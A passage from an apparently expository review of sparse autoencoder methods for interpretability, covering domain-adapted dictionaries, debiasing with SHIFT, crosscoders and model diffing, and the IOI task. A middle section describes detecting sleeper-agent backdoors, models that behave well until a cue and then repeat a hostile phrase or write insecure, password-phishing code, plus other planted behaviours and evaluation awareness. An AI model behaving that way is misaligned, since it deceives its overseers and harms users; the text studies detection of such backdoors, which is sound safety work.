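| Near 0 | 3.0 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 43% |
| 1 | 7.6 | 99.9% |
| 500 | 9.0 | Practically 100% |

Muhamed and colleagues used tilts of 500 and of a billion, so the badly reconstructed tokens dominated every step.

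Within a batch, a strong tilt makes a latent's value depend much less on how often it fires. But a concept that occurs once in a million tokens appears in only about one of every 244 batches of 4,096 tokens, and the tilt does nothing for it in the others, so retrieval is still necessary. The worst-reconstructed token may also have nothing to do with a rare concept. Kissane and colleagues had to exclude a small share of tokens with extremely large activations from their figures, and a tilted loss would concentrate on such tokens if they stayed in the training data.

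### Control against coverage

Muhamed and colleagues first tried the tilted loss on a toy problem, a dictionary of only 64 latents for a tiny model trained on children's stories. Compared with ordinary training, it reduced the largest reconstruction errors but slightly raised the average one. The latents' directions were more spread out, and some latents became very specialised while others became very broad. One broad latent responded to "text related to children's stories, simple narratives, and basic concepts", which describes nearly everything in a dataset that contains only children's stories.

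On physics text, tilted fine-tuning covered more of the rare tokens than ordinary fine-tuning did. Its latents were also easier to describe, as measured by how well a language model could predict when a latent fires from its description. Ordinary fine-tuning did no better than the baseline on this score, despite its better reconstruction. Muhamed and colleagues attribute the tilted dictionary's advantage to its broader latents. If they are right, part of the gain comes from latents that need only a general description, which may not be the ones someone looking for rare concepts wants.

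They describe a trade-off between control and coverage. Ordinary training yields narrow latents that are good for changing one particular thing in the model, but it may miss rare concepts. Tilted training catches more of those but is less precise, so they recommend it for detection. For example, someone could mark the latents associated with dangerous subjects and investigate whenever one fires strongly. Their evidence for this use is indirect because they measured coverage, strength of firing and description scores but did not test detection on labelled rare cases. Prediction error stayed competitive only at an L0 of about 85 to 100 on physics and 100 to 140 on toxic text.

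Muhamed and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that tilting makes latents more interpretable, because it shortens the code needed to record which latents fire. If a latent fires with probability $p$, recording whether it fired takes on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per token. In their illustration, 900 tokens come from a common group and 100 from a rare one. Tilting raises the firing probability in the common group from 0.10 to 0.12 and lowers it in the rare group from 0.50 to 0.10. They calculate a saving of 25.2 bits per latent, but this relies on an arithmetic slip. The cost per common token is 0.060 bits, and they use 0.031. With the correct value, the common group costs 54.3 bits more and the rare group saves 53.1, so the tilted dictionary comes out slightly worse. Other numbers would satisfy the argument's condition, but these don't.

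### Removing a gender cue

The paper's practical test uses fine-tuning without the tilt. The task is to classify biographies as those of professors or nurses. All the professors in the training set are men and all the nurses are women, so a classifier can score well by learning gender. The test set has equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

Sam Marks and colleagues designed a method called SHIFT for this situation. It finds the latents that most affect the classifier's output, removes those unrelated to the task, and optionally retrains the classifier's last step on the same biased data. Muhamed and colleagues applied it to a classifier built on Pythia-70M, once with general dictionaries and once with specialized ones. To make the specialized dictionaries, they used five biographies to retrieve 8 million tokens and fine-tuned the dictionaries at every layer. They also cut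 the general dictionaries to an eighth of their width to imitate a dictionary that lacks many of the relevant latents.

| Dictionary used with SHIFT | Profession accuracy | Worst group | Worst group after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original classifier) | 61.9% | 24.4% | – |
| General | 88.5% | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialized | 90.2% | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to an eighth | 80.5% | 48.6% | 57.1% |
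| Specialized, cut to an eighth | 89.6% | 78.8% | 88.5% |

"Worst group" is the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession the classifier handles worst. The paper's headline gain of 12.5% is in percentage points, from 76.0% to 88.5%. After retraining, the gain is only half a point, so specialising a full-width dictionary helps little if the classifier is also retrained. The narrow dictionary benefits much more, with fine-tuning raising its worst-group accuracy after retraining from 57.1% to 88.5%.

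Muhamed and colleagues selected up to 200 latents by their measured effect on gender predictions in balanced data, rather than having people judge the latents from their descriptions. This made the task easier than it would be in practice. Someone with labelled balanced data could train a classifier on it directly, which gave 93.0% overall and 91.9% on the worst group.

The gender cue itself may be too simple. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* reports that deleting gender-related words from the biased training data gave a classifier 92.7% accuracy on balanced data, though on a different language model. That classifier used the model's embedding-layer activations, before any further processing. The post concludes that the task is too simple to validate SHIFT. The task is also an odd test for a method aimed at rare concepts, since "he" and "she" are among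 the most frequent words in English. The test shows that fine-tuning can restore useful latents to an inadequate dictionary, but not that it finds concepts a good general dictionary would miss.

### Training a second dictionary on the errors

Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, took the same approach as Drori's residual dictionary and applied it with far more text. The second dictionary reads the original activation and predicts the general dictionary's error, $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$:

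$$\hat{\mathbf{e}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}^{\text{res}}\,\sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}^{\text{res}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}^{\text{res}})$$

Its loss is the usual one, with the error as the target:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{e} - \hat{\mathbf{e}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S$$

The final reconstruction is $\hat{\mathbf{x}} + \hat{\mathbf{e}}$. The second decoder has no constant offset, so when none of its latents fires, the output equals the general dictionary's. Several residual dictionaries for different domains can be added in the same way. The name "boosting" comes from machine learning, where it means training models in sequence, each on the errors left by the earlier ones. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this without targeting a domain, to get later dictionaries to learn different latents from earlier ones.

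Koriagin and colleagues trained a residual dictionary of 1,024 latents for each domain, using layer 24 of the base versions of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each one on a billion tokens. About five of its latents are active per token, in addition to about 50 from the general dictionary. The table gives the variance explained before and after adding the residual dictionary.

| Text | Qwen, general | Qwen, boosted | Llama, general | Llama, boosted |
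|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 71.6% | 55.1% | 70.2% |
| Russian | 45.5% | 72.5% | 65.7% | 71.3% |
| United Nations debates | 69.3% | 77.4% | 66.8% | 75.6% |

The largest gain in the table is for Qwen on Russian, where the error in predicting the next token also fell from 4.72 to 2.06. Gains in other languages were similar, and Japanese rose from 34.8% to 69.5%. The variance explained on general text changed by less than 1% in every case.

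The new latents seem to represent domain concepts, such as thermal stability or the formation of supramolecular structures. A language model also predicted from descriptions when these latents would fire more accurately than it did for the general latents (0.75 against 0.67 on one measure). However, it was tested on chemistry text for the new latents and web text for the general ones, so the text may explain some of the difference. Better reconstruction may not show that the new latents learned the domain either, since partly random SAEs also reconstructed activations well in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). A residual dictionary with frozen random directions would show how much of the gain comes from learning the domain and how much from having five more active latents.

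### What a leftover direction represents

Koriagin and colleagues, like Drori, found that the residual latents were less similar to general latents than latents from other methods were, and took this as evidence that they represent new concepts. But some of this difference comes from the subtraction. Suppose that a concept adds the vector (3, 4) to an activation, and the closest general latent points along (1, 0). The general latent can fire with strength 3, which leaves an error of (0, 4). A residual latent would then learn the direction (0, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0 with the general latent. A dictionary trained from scratch could learn the concept's true direction, (0.6, 0.8), which has a cosine similarity of 0.6. The residual latent therefore looks newer by this measure, even though both latents respond to the same concept.

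This also affects steering. In the example, the residual latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.8 with the concept's, so steering with it alone would push the model in a somewhat different direction. The general latent supplies the missing part, so steering along the concept's direction would require changing both latents together. Drori's result on firing rates avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the latents' directions.

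### How much to keep

Koriagin and colleagues compared boosting with three other ways of adapting the same Qwen dictionary. The first adds 1,024 new latents to the general dictionary and trains only those. The second, stitching, fine-tunes the whole dictionary, then copies the 1,024 latents that changed most back into the original. The third, full fine-tuning, continues to train all the weights on domain text. Each method used a billion tokens per domain. The last column gives the variance explained on general text after adaptation, as a range across the three domains. The unadapted dictionary explained 71.9%.

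| Method | UN debates | Chemistry | Russian | General text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting | 77.4% | 71.6% | 72.5% | 71.9% |
| Added latents | 77.4% | 72.6% | 74.1% | 70.8–71.6% |
| Stitching | 70.3% | 59.0% | 50.5% | 70.2–71.9% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.0% | 83.7% | 82.9% | 44.8–51.7% |

Full fine-tuning explains 8 to 12 points more of the variance in each domain than boosting does, with fewer active latents, but it loses 20 to 27 points on general text. Adding latents equals or slightly beats boosting in the domains, but it uses more active latents and loses up to a point on general text. These figures do not support Koriagin and colleagues' claim that boosting has the best domain performance.

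The difference between boosting and added latents is small enough that other choices could reverse it. When Koriagin and colleagues let ten residual latents fire per token instead of five, boosting explained 78.1% on the UN debates with an average of 66 active latents, while added latents explained 77.4% with an average of 64. They also report the general-text score of the same three combined residual dictionaries as 71.5%, 71.2% and 71.3% in different tables, so gaps of a few tenths of a point mean little. Boosting has an advantage when several domains are combined. With all three residual dictionaries active, it lost less than a point on general text, while added latents lost between one and two.

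Variance explained is also not enough to rank these methods. *ReSAE* (2026) applies subtraction across a model's layers, removing the linearly predictable part of each activation and training a dictionary on the remainder. Its dictionaries explained less variance than ordinary ones, but their directions overlapped less, and they preserved the model's predictions better when reconstructions replaced the activations at several layers at once.

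Boosting also needs much more text than Drori had. Koriagin and colleagues found that residual dictionaries trained on fewer than 100 million tokens could reduce the variance explained on general text by up to 31%, because poorly formed latents fired where they shouldn't. The damage was negligible after about 200 million tokens. That much text exists for chemistry or Russian, but probably not for a rare danger such as one class of weapon, unless researchers generate it, as Anthropic did. Drori's 1 to 10 million tokens did produce latents that seldom fired on web text, so the requirement may depend on the SAE design. However, he did not report how his residual dictionaries affected reconstruction of web text.

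### Light and heavy fine-tuning

Fine-tuning left Drori's latents almost unchanged but ruined Koriagin and colleagues' general dictionary. The amount of training probably explains much of the difference, since Drori trained on at most 10 million tokens and Koriagin and colleagues trained on a billion. Muhamed and colleagues used only 13.9 million, and their ten latents also mostly kept their descriptions.

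In small experiments on artificial data, Barin-Pacela and colleagues started a dictionary-learning procedure from either an SAE's directions or random ones. For two SAE designs, starting from the SAE's directions saved roughly 20 to 50 rounds of training, but both starting points led to directions equally close to the true ones. If language model activations behave similarly, starting from a general dictionary would speed up fine-tuning, but enough training on one domain would produce much the same dictionary as training on it from scratch.

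After light fine-tuning, existing descriptions of the latents are still mostly accurate, but there are few new latents to describe. Heavy fine-tuning gives the dictionary new content but makes the old descriptions unreliable. *SharedSAE* (2026) deals with a similar problem across language models by freezing the shared latents and their descriptions and training only a new encoder, decoder and offsets for each model it adds. Fine-tuning is less of a problem when a dictionary has a single use. *AnyBottle* (2026), which builds classifiers from small sets of concepts, fine-tunes a separate copy of a pretrained dictionary for each dataset, so no copy has to work on anything else.

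### Noticing things outside the domain

These choices determine what an adapted dictionary can still represent when the text is about something else:

| Method | What remains of the general latents | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Direct training on the domain | Nothing | Only concepts that also occur in the domain |
| Light fine-tuning | Nearly everything, slightly shifted | About as much as before |
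| Heavy fine-tuning | Little that one can rely on | Much poorer reconstruction |
| Added latents | Everything | As before, with some interference |
| Boosting | Everything, exactly | As before, if the residual latents stay silent |

A dictionary can help detect unfamiliar text even without a latent for it. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) found that text unlike a model's training data activates more latents and often has a larger reconstruction error. On chemistry, the Qwen dictionary used 47 latents per token, fewer than the 50 on general text, but the variance explained dropped from 72% to 57%, so the error was the better signal there. Boosting lowers the error on the chosen domain and leaves the general dictionary's error unchanged elsewhere, so the error should still help detect other unfamiliar subjects. But as Muhamed and colleagues point out, a large error only shows that something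 is missing and does not distinguish one rare concept from another.

None of these methods helps with a concept that is rare in web text and absent from the chosen domain. Retrieval narrows the search further because it returns text resembling the seed examples people already had. Muhamed and colleagues list this dependence among their method's limitations. Within a domain, latents can still be more specific than the choice of text implied. Drori's mathematics dictionaries had one latent for the base case of a proof by induction and another for expressions rewritten in factorised form. Nobody specified these concepts in advance, but a reader of mathematics textbooks would expect them. Drori did not test whether the model uses these latents.

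## A planted behaviour: fine-tuning the dictionary along with the model

The methods for adapting a dictionary to a new domain change the text but not the language model. Developers also change the model, and they may want to know what the change did inside it. Model diffing is the comparison of the model before and after such a change. Anthropic likens it to the tools that show programmers which 50 lines an update changed, so that they don't have to review a million.

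In December 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried this in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* on sleeper agents, models trained to behave well until a particular cue appears in the prompt. After the cue, one of their models repeated a hostile phrase and another wrote code with security holes. The researchers described their results as preliminary.

### Four stages in two orders

The method fine-tunes copies of one dictionary on different combinations of model and text. "Planted text" means examples of the hidden behaviour, which made up 1% of the mixture in the right-hand column.

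| | Ordinary text | Ordinary text plus planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Stage S (start) | Stage D (data) |
| Sleeper agent | Stage M (model) | Stage F (final) |

1. Train a dictionary of 256,000 latents on the original model and ordinary text (S).
2. Fine-tune one copy on the original model with the planted text added (D), then continue on the sleeper agent with the same text (F).
3. Fine-tune another copy in the opposite order, changing the model first (M) and the text afterwards (F).
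4. Compare each latent's direction before and after the last step of each route.

The comparison works because fine-tuning keeps the latents in the same order, so latent 500 at stage D is the same unit as latent 500 at stage F. For each latent *i*, the method computes two cosine similarities:

$$c_i^{\text{model}} = \cos(\mathbf{d}_i^{D}, \mathbf{d}_i^{F}), \qquad c_i^{\text{text}} = \cos(\mathbf{d}_i^{M}, \mathbf{d}_i^{F'})$$

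The prime marks the second route's final dictionary, which is separate from the first route's. A low value means the latent's direction rotated a lot when only the model changed, or when only the text changed.

One order isn't enough, because a latent can turn for reasons that have nothing to do with the hidden behaviour. In an idealised case, three kinds of latent would behave like this:

| What the latent follows | Last step changes the model (D to F) | Last step changes the text (M to F) |
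|---|---|---|
| Wording of the planted text, in any model | Little turning, since it adjusted at D | Turns |
| A general shift in the sleeper agent's activations | Turns | Little turning, since it adjusted at M |
| What the sleeper agent computes on the planted text | Turns | Turns |

Only the latents in the bottom row rotate on both routes. Bricken and colleagues checked this by plotting the two steps of a single route against each other, and in that plot the latents of interest were mixed in with irrelevant ones.

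### What stood out, and how they checked it

In the model with the hostile phrase, 169 latents, fewer than one in a thousand, had a cosine similarity below 0.7 on both measures. That is few enough for a person to read. The latent that rotated most fired only on text where the model wrote in its reasoning that the cue was absent and that it should therefore be helpful. Another of the most extreme latents fired where the model wrote that the cue was present. A third fired on a mixture of things unrelated to the behaviour.

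To count the relevant latents, the researchers showed Claude the 20 passages on which each latent fired most strongly and asked it to flag anything connected with the phrase, the cue or deception. They did the same for 500 random latents and repeated this in other settings.

| Experiment | Flagged among latents that turned on both routes | Flagged among random latents |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile phrase | 12% | 4% |
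| Same planted text, but a pretrained model instead of the sleeper agent | 17% | 3% |
| Insecure code | 17% | 4% |
| Insecure code, full-size Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |

In the first experiment, 12% is about 20 latents, compared with about 7 expected at the random rate. The flag is also loose. At 4%, it would pick out about 10,000 latents across the whole dictionary, so being flagged is weak evidence about any single latent.

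It also missed some latents. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the latent that turned most went unflagged because it fired on a harmless-looking instruction, and the cue came just before that, outside the 40-token fragments Claude was reading.

The second row is the control. No model in that experiment had learned the hidden behaviour, yet the method flagged a larger share of latents than in the real experiment, because the planted text alone was enough to turn them. However, these latents had turned less than those in the real experiment, and they mostly fired on single words of the repeated phrase. Bricken and colleagues concluded that the method is sensitive but not specific, so each candidate needs a separate test.

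They tested the latents by steering with them. When they removed the cue from the prompt and added the direction of the latent for "cue present", the model's output stated its hostile aim and repeated the phrase. Many attempts at steering with the control's latents never produced the behaviour. For the insecure-code model, steering with one of the two most extreme latents produced code that asked users to type in their passwords.

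Removing the behaviour was harder than switching it on, which took only one latent. With the cue in the prompt, setting that latent to zero had no effect, so the model could evidently produce the behaviour without it. Setting the 10 latents with the most similar directions to zero changed the written reasoning from hostile to helpful, and so did zeroing larger groups of up to 200. The published examples are individual replies, with no success rates.

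### Reading the changed model with a frozen dictionary

A simpler approach, which Galichin and colleagues also took, is to run both models' activations through an unchanged dictionary. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) does this with the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B. Chopra fine-tuned four copies of the model, each on one task, and compared every copy with the original on held-out examples. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the two models' activations and between their latents for the widest dictionary.

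| Fine-tuning task | Activations, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 7 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| Arithmetic problems | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

The tool-calling copy had only 50 training examples, against 2,000 for the others. Chopra concludes that stable activations hide a large change in meaning.

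Part of the gap is expected from the arithmetic. Suppose every activation has a large constant component and fine-tuning replaces one concept with another, so that (10, 1, 0) becomes (10, 0, 1). The cosine similarity between the two is 0.99. If the dictionary's offset absorbs the constant, the latents go from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and their cosine similarity is 0. A high similarity between raw activations is therefore weak evidence that little has changed. Latents can also exaggerate a change, because a latent just above its threshold can switch off after a tiny movement. Comparison with a random change of the same size would show how much of the drop comes from this threshold effect, but Chopra does not report one.

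To find the latents responsible, he computed the differences between the two models' activations, found the main directions along which these differences varied, and shifted the original activations along each direction. He then selected the directions that switched the most latents on or off and looked up existing descriptions of the affected latents, which a language model sorted into seven categories. At layer 22, 40% of the switched latents for logical inference and 25% of those for arithmetic concerned computer code, although neither task involves programming.

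These percentages come from small counts, because Chopra kept ten switched latents for each unusual direction. The 40% is four latents out of ten. His claim that safety training mostly affects early layers is based on 30 switched latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, which means three unusual directions against one. But by the similarity scores in the table, refusal training changed layer 22 more than layer 7, as did training on the other tasks.

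Chopra takes the unrelated latents as a sign that fine-tuning disturbs concepts unrelated to the trained behaviour, but they could also appear because a frozen dictionary has to represent any new concept as a mixture of old latents, some of which may have nothing to do with it. His comparison of dictionary widths fits this second explanation. As the dictionary grew from 16,000 to 262,000 latents, the share of switched latents at layer 22 that he classed as unrelated oddities fell from 42.5% to 12% for tool calling and from 40% to 10% for refusals. There was no consistent trend at layer 7.

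A frozen dictionary needs no retraining, and its existing descriptions still apply. Wang and colleagues used one to study emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour after narrow fine-tuning. According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026), they searched about 1,000 latents, compared with 169 in the sleeper agent experiment.

### One dictionary for both models

Lindsey and colleagues had proposed another approach, the crosscoder, on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread in October 2024. It learns to reconstruct the activations of two models, *A* and *B*, at once. Each latent has one strength, which both models share, and a separate direction for each model:

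$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{m} = \mathbf{b}^{m} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^{m}, \qquad m \in \{A, B\}$$

The original version penalises each latent by its strength times the summed lengths of its two directions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_m \|\mathbf{x}^m - \hat{\mathbf{x}}^m\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\left(\|\mathbf{d}_i^A\|_2 + \|\mathbf{d}_i^B\|_2\right)\right]$$

If a concept exists only in the fine-tuned model *B*, its direction in *A* should shrink to zero. The share $\|\mathbf{d}_i^B\| / (\|\mathbf{d}_i^A\| + \|\mathbf{d}_i^B\|)$ is then close to 1, while it is about 0.5 for a concept that both models use equally. In a crosscoder with a million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, the latents fell into three clear groups, with 4,000 to 5,000 exclusive to each model. Most of the exclusive latents were hard to interpret.

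Minder and colleagues showed that many exclusive latents are artefacts of the penalty. In what they call complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a direction that the base model really has. Suppose a latent has strength $f$ and its concept has true length $s$ in one of the models. If the crosscoder gives it length $b$ there, the cost is $f^2(s-b)^2 + \lambda f b$, which is smallest at

$$b = \max\left(0,\ s - \frac{\lambda}{2f}\right)$$

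With the invented values $\lambda = 4$ and $f = 2$, the penalty shortens every length by 1, stopping at 0. A concept with length 3 in the chat model and 0.8 in the base model gets lengths 2 and 0, so it looks exclusive to the chat model although the base model has it at about a quarter of the strength.

Minder and colleagues call the other artefact latent decoupling. One shared latent with a direction of length 1 in each model incurs a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda f$. Two exclusive latents, one per model, that fire on the same tokens incur the same total penalty, $\lambda f + \lambda f$. The loss therefore does not favour the shared latent, and Minder and colleagues found pairs of exclusive latents with identical directions.

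They detect both artefacts by taking a supposedly chat-only latent and asking how much of it the base model's activations contain:

$$\beta_i^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_{\mathbf{x}} \|\beta f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{chat}} - \mathbf{x}^{\text{base}}\|_2^2, \qquad \nu_i = \frac{\beta_i^{\text{base}}}{\beta_i^{\text{chat}}}$$

A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. On Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 chat-only latents from the original design failed the test. A BatchTopK crosscoder largely avoided the problem because it does not penalize lengths and it limits how many latents can be active, so two duplicate latents take up two places where a shared one would take up one.

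Minder and colleagues also tested whether these latents matter for behaviour. They added chat-only latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model and measured how close the predictions were to the chat model's own. With BatchTopK, the half of the latents ranked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap on the opening tokens of a reply, while the other half closed 6%. In the original design, ranking latents by the lengths of their directions did not identify the important ones.

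### Crosscoders on planted behaviours

Bricken and colleagues reported that an early crosscoder found latents for the sleeper agent's behaviour but couldn't separate them from many unrelated differences. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025), Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues traced part of the problem to latents competing for limited places in the dictionary. Because an exclusive latent reduces the error in only one model, while a shared latent reduces it in both, the exclusive latent must fire more often or cover several concepts to be learned. In their models, exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones and tended to mix unrelated contexts.

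To fix this, they designated about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents as shared and penalised them much less, so that these would absorb what the two models have in common. On the sleeper agent with the hostile phrase, about 90% of the exclusive latents then related to the planted behaviour. This figure is not directly comparable with the 12% from the stage-wise method, because the latents were chosen and judged differently.

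Kassem and colleagues address behaviours that change the activations only slightly. They reserve most of the latents for differences between the models and add a loss term that makes these latents predict the difference between the two activations. They also have each model answer general prompts, then run both sets of answers through both models. They tested this on ten models with planted behaviours, such as believing a false fact, hiding a word or giving harmful advice. They examined only the top three latents for each model, and in all ten models one of these steered the planted behaviour. The designated-shared design succeeded on six models and a plain BatchTopK crosscoder on about four. As a control, they compared a model with an identical copy of itself, and every reserved latent had almost the same length in both.

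An even more direct approach is to train an ordinary SAE on the difference between the two models' activations. Kumar (2026), *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, used this to isolate a planted coding behaviour in a model of 360 million parameters, with a score of 0.40, while a crosscoder scored about 0.01. No latent could have scored above 0.40, because each counted as active on only the top 5% of examples and the cue appeared in 20% of all examples. The crosscoder's score is suspiciously low, since a latent firing on a random 5% of examples would have scored about 0.08. This suggests a problem with this particular crosscoder more than with crosscoders in general.

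### Recovering an answer and discovering one

The researchers planted the behaviour in all these tests, so the tests measure whether a method can recover an answer that is already known. The stage-wise experiment used the known answer at several points. The dictionary's training data included the planted text, the instructions to Claude named the phrase and the cue, and steering counted as a success when it produced the expected words.

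Some of the result could have been found without knowing the planted behaviour. The two latents tied to the cue were among those that turned most, so someone inspecting the latents in that order would have found them early. The planted text is harder to do without, because an auditor who suspects a hidden behaviour usually doesn't have examples of it. Without examples, the auditor has only the change of model to work with, and that did not separate the relevant latents. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge this dependence as a limitation and add that their method may be unusually well suited to narrow, repetitive behaviours.

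Kassem and colleagues included the fine-tuning data by default but report similar results without it. Their contrasting answers can replace that data when a behaviour affects replies to ordinary prompts. But none of their ten models had a behaviour triggered by a secret cue. Without its cue, a sleeper agent would give normal-looking answers, and the two models might hardly differ on them.

A crosscoder needs no labels and, unlike a frozen dictionary, can describe a concept that the original model lacks. But Minder and colleagues point out that it can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses on new inputs. The two models share a single strength for each latent, so the crosscoder may give the old concept a chat-only latent on those inputs. The same distinction is at issue in the disagreement over whether refusal training creates new concepts or reuses old ones.

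Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) planted no behaviour in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, so their work comes closer to discovery. They argue that ordinary evaluations test for behaviours somebody has already thought of, and that comparing models could expose others. They also report that Anthropic, in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, used model diffing to track how behaviour linked to evaluation awareness emerged during training.

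Their crosscoder reserves some latents for each model by fixing those latents' directions for the other model at zero. On artificial data with known concepts, this design found more of the concepts unique to one model, usually with more false alarms. They accept the false alarms because, in a safety audit, missing a difference is worse than making an unnecessary check.

They compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B and found a Qwen latent for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and a Llama latent for American exceptionalism. Steering with these latents changed the models' answers as the descriptions predicted. An ordinary crosscoder found only a broad version of the Qwen latent. Someone comparing a Chinese model with an American one might have guessed at such differences, but not at how narrow some of the Qwen latents were. They also compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek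 model and found a GPT-OSS latent that controls whether the model refuses to reproduce copyrighted text.

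## A sentence-completion task with known variables: labelled against learned dictionaries

In the sleeper agent experiments, the researchers had planted what they were looking for. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, instead used a task that a model had learned on its own and whose internal steps other researchers had already worked out. They built a dictionary by hand from the variables in those steps, then measured how close SAEs came to it.

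### The task and its three variables

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of "gave", so researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI). Wang and colleagues traced the calculation to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. It computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each earlier token, and copies most from the tokens whose keys best match the query.

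Wang and colleagues found that some heads detect which name occurs twice and whether it came first or second. Other heads move this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the "name mover" heads attend less to the repeated name and copy the other name to the output. The calculation depends on three variables: the repeated name (John), the other name (Mary) and their order (here, Mary comes first).

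Makelov and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's. A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. The difference averaged about 3.3 on the test sentences, and at that value the correct name is roughly 27 times as probable as the repeated one.

### A dictionary made of averages

The activations in this study are vectors of 64 numbers inside single heads, such as queries, keys and outputs, and not the state of a whole layer. Makelov and colleagues approximated each one as the overall average plus one vector for each variable's value:

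$$\mathbf{a} \approx \bar{\mathbf{a}} + \mathbf{u}_{\text{other}=\text{Mary}} + \mathbf{u}_{\text{repeated}=\text{John}} + \mathbf{u}_{\text{order}=\text{other first}}$$

The vector for a value is the average activation over the sentences with that value, minus the overall average:

$$\mathbf{u}_{\text{other}=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{a} \mid \text{other}=\text{Mary}] - \bar{\mathbf{a}}$$

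This applies difference-in-means to every value of every variable. In an invented two-dimensional example, suppose the overall average is (5, 5). Sentences where Mary is the other name average (7, 5), those that repeat John average (5, 4), and those where the other name comes first average (6, 5). Subtracting the overall average gives the vectors (2, 0), (0, −1) and (1, 0). The dictionary adds these to the overall average, so it predicts (8, 4) for every sentence with these three values, whatever the store or the drink.

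Averaging isolates the vector for Mary because the repeated name and the order vary independently of her name, so their effects cancel out. When the variables are correlated, Makelov and colleagues recommend fitting all the vectors together by least squares.

The task uses 216 names, so 434 vectors cover all 92,880 combinations of the three variables. Exactly three latents are active on each sentence, always at full strength. An SAE has more freedom because its latents can vary in strength, but the variables in this task are categorical. The construction also guards against irrelevant labels, because a variable's vectors shrink to zero as the number of sentences grows if a linear classifier can't predict that variable from the activations.

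### Three tests of the labelled dictionary

The first test replaces activations with their reconstructions and checks how much of the logit difference survives. Makelov and colleagues call this sufficiency. They also tested necessity, which means removing the reconstruction and keeping only the average activation and the reconstruction error. Write $L_{\text{clean}}$ for the normal logit difference, $L_{\text{mean}}$ for the one with only the average in place, and $L_{\text{error}}$ for the one with the average plus the error. Then

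$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{|L_{\text{error}} - L_{\text{mean}}|}{|L_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{mean}}|}$$

If the values were 3.3 in the normal case, 0.3 with the average alone and 0.6 with the average plus the error, the score would be 1 − (0.6 − 0.3)/(3.3 − 0.3) = 0.9. A score near 1 means the dictionary left almost nothing useful in the error. The baseline is the average rather than zero because the average preserves what all the sentences share, such as grammar. The researchers intervened on whole groups of heads that do the same job because GPT-2 has backup heads that can take over when a single head fails. The labelled dictionary did well on both measures in every group.

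In the second test, they changed one variable by swapping one latent. To turn Mary into Mike, they computed

$$\mathbf{a}_{\text{edited}} = \mathbf{a} - \mathbf{u}_{\text{other}=\text{Mary}} + \mathbf{u}_{\text{other}=\text{Mike}}$$

They compared the model's next word after each edit with the word it produced when they inserted the real activations from a sentence about Mike. The two words matched more than 80% of the time for every variable and group of heads. But edits to the repeated name are a weak test, because the model often gave the same answer without an edit.

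The third test is whether people can interpret the latents. A labelled dictionary passes automatically, because each latent has one meaning by construction. Makelov and colleagues therefore used it for a harder task, explaining how strongly a head attends to each name. That strength depends on the product of a query and a key, which splits into products between pairs of latents. Most of these were close to zero, and the large ones mostly matched the account by Wang and colleagues.

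### Training on the task or on web text

The researchers then trained SAEs on the same heads, some on IOI sentences and some on web text.

| | Task SAEs | Web-text SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 20,000 IOI sentences | 250 million activations from OpenWebText |
| Latents | 1,024 | 8,192, of which 20–90% never or almost never fired |
| L0, on their own kind of text | Below 25 for most | Between 2 and 12 for most |
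| Latents changed per edit | 2, 4 or 6, with partial success | Often 32 or more for a noticeable effect |

To be fair to SAEs, the editing test did not require them to have latents that matched the three variables. Instead, a search removed some latents active in the original sentence and added some active in the target sentence, choosing those that brought the activation closest to the target. The search could choose different latents for every sentence, which gives SAEs an advantage over the labelled dictionary.

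The task SAEs reconstructed the activations considerably worse than the labelled dictionary, though not disastrously. They could edit the order, and to a small extent the other name, but they needed more latents and changed more of the activation. The web-text SAEs reconstructed the activations even worse, and their successful edits sometimes replaced nearly everything in the reconstruction.

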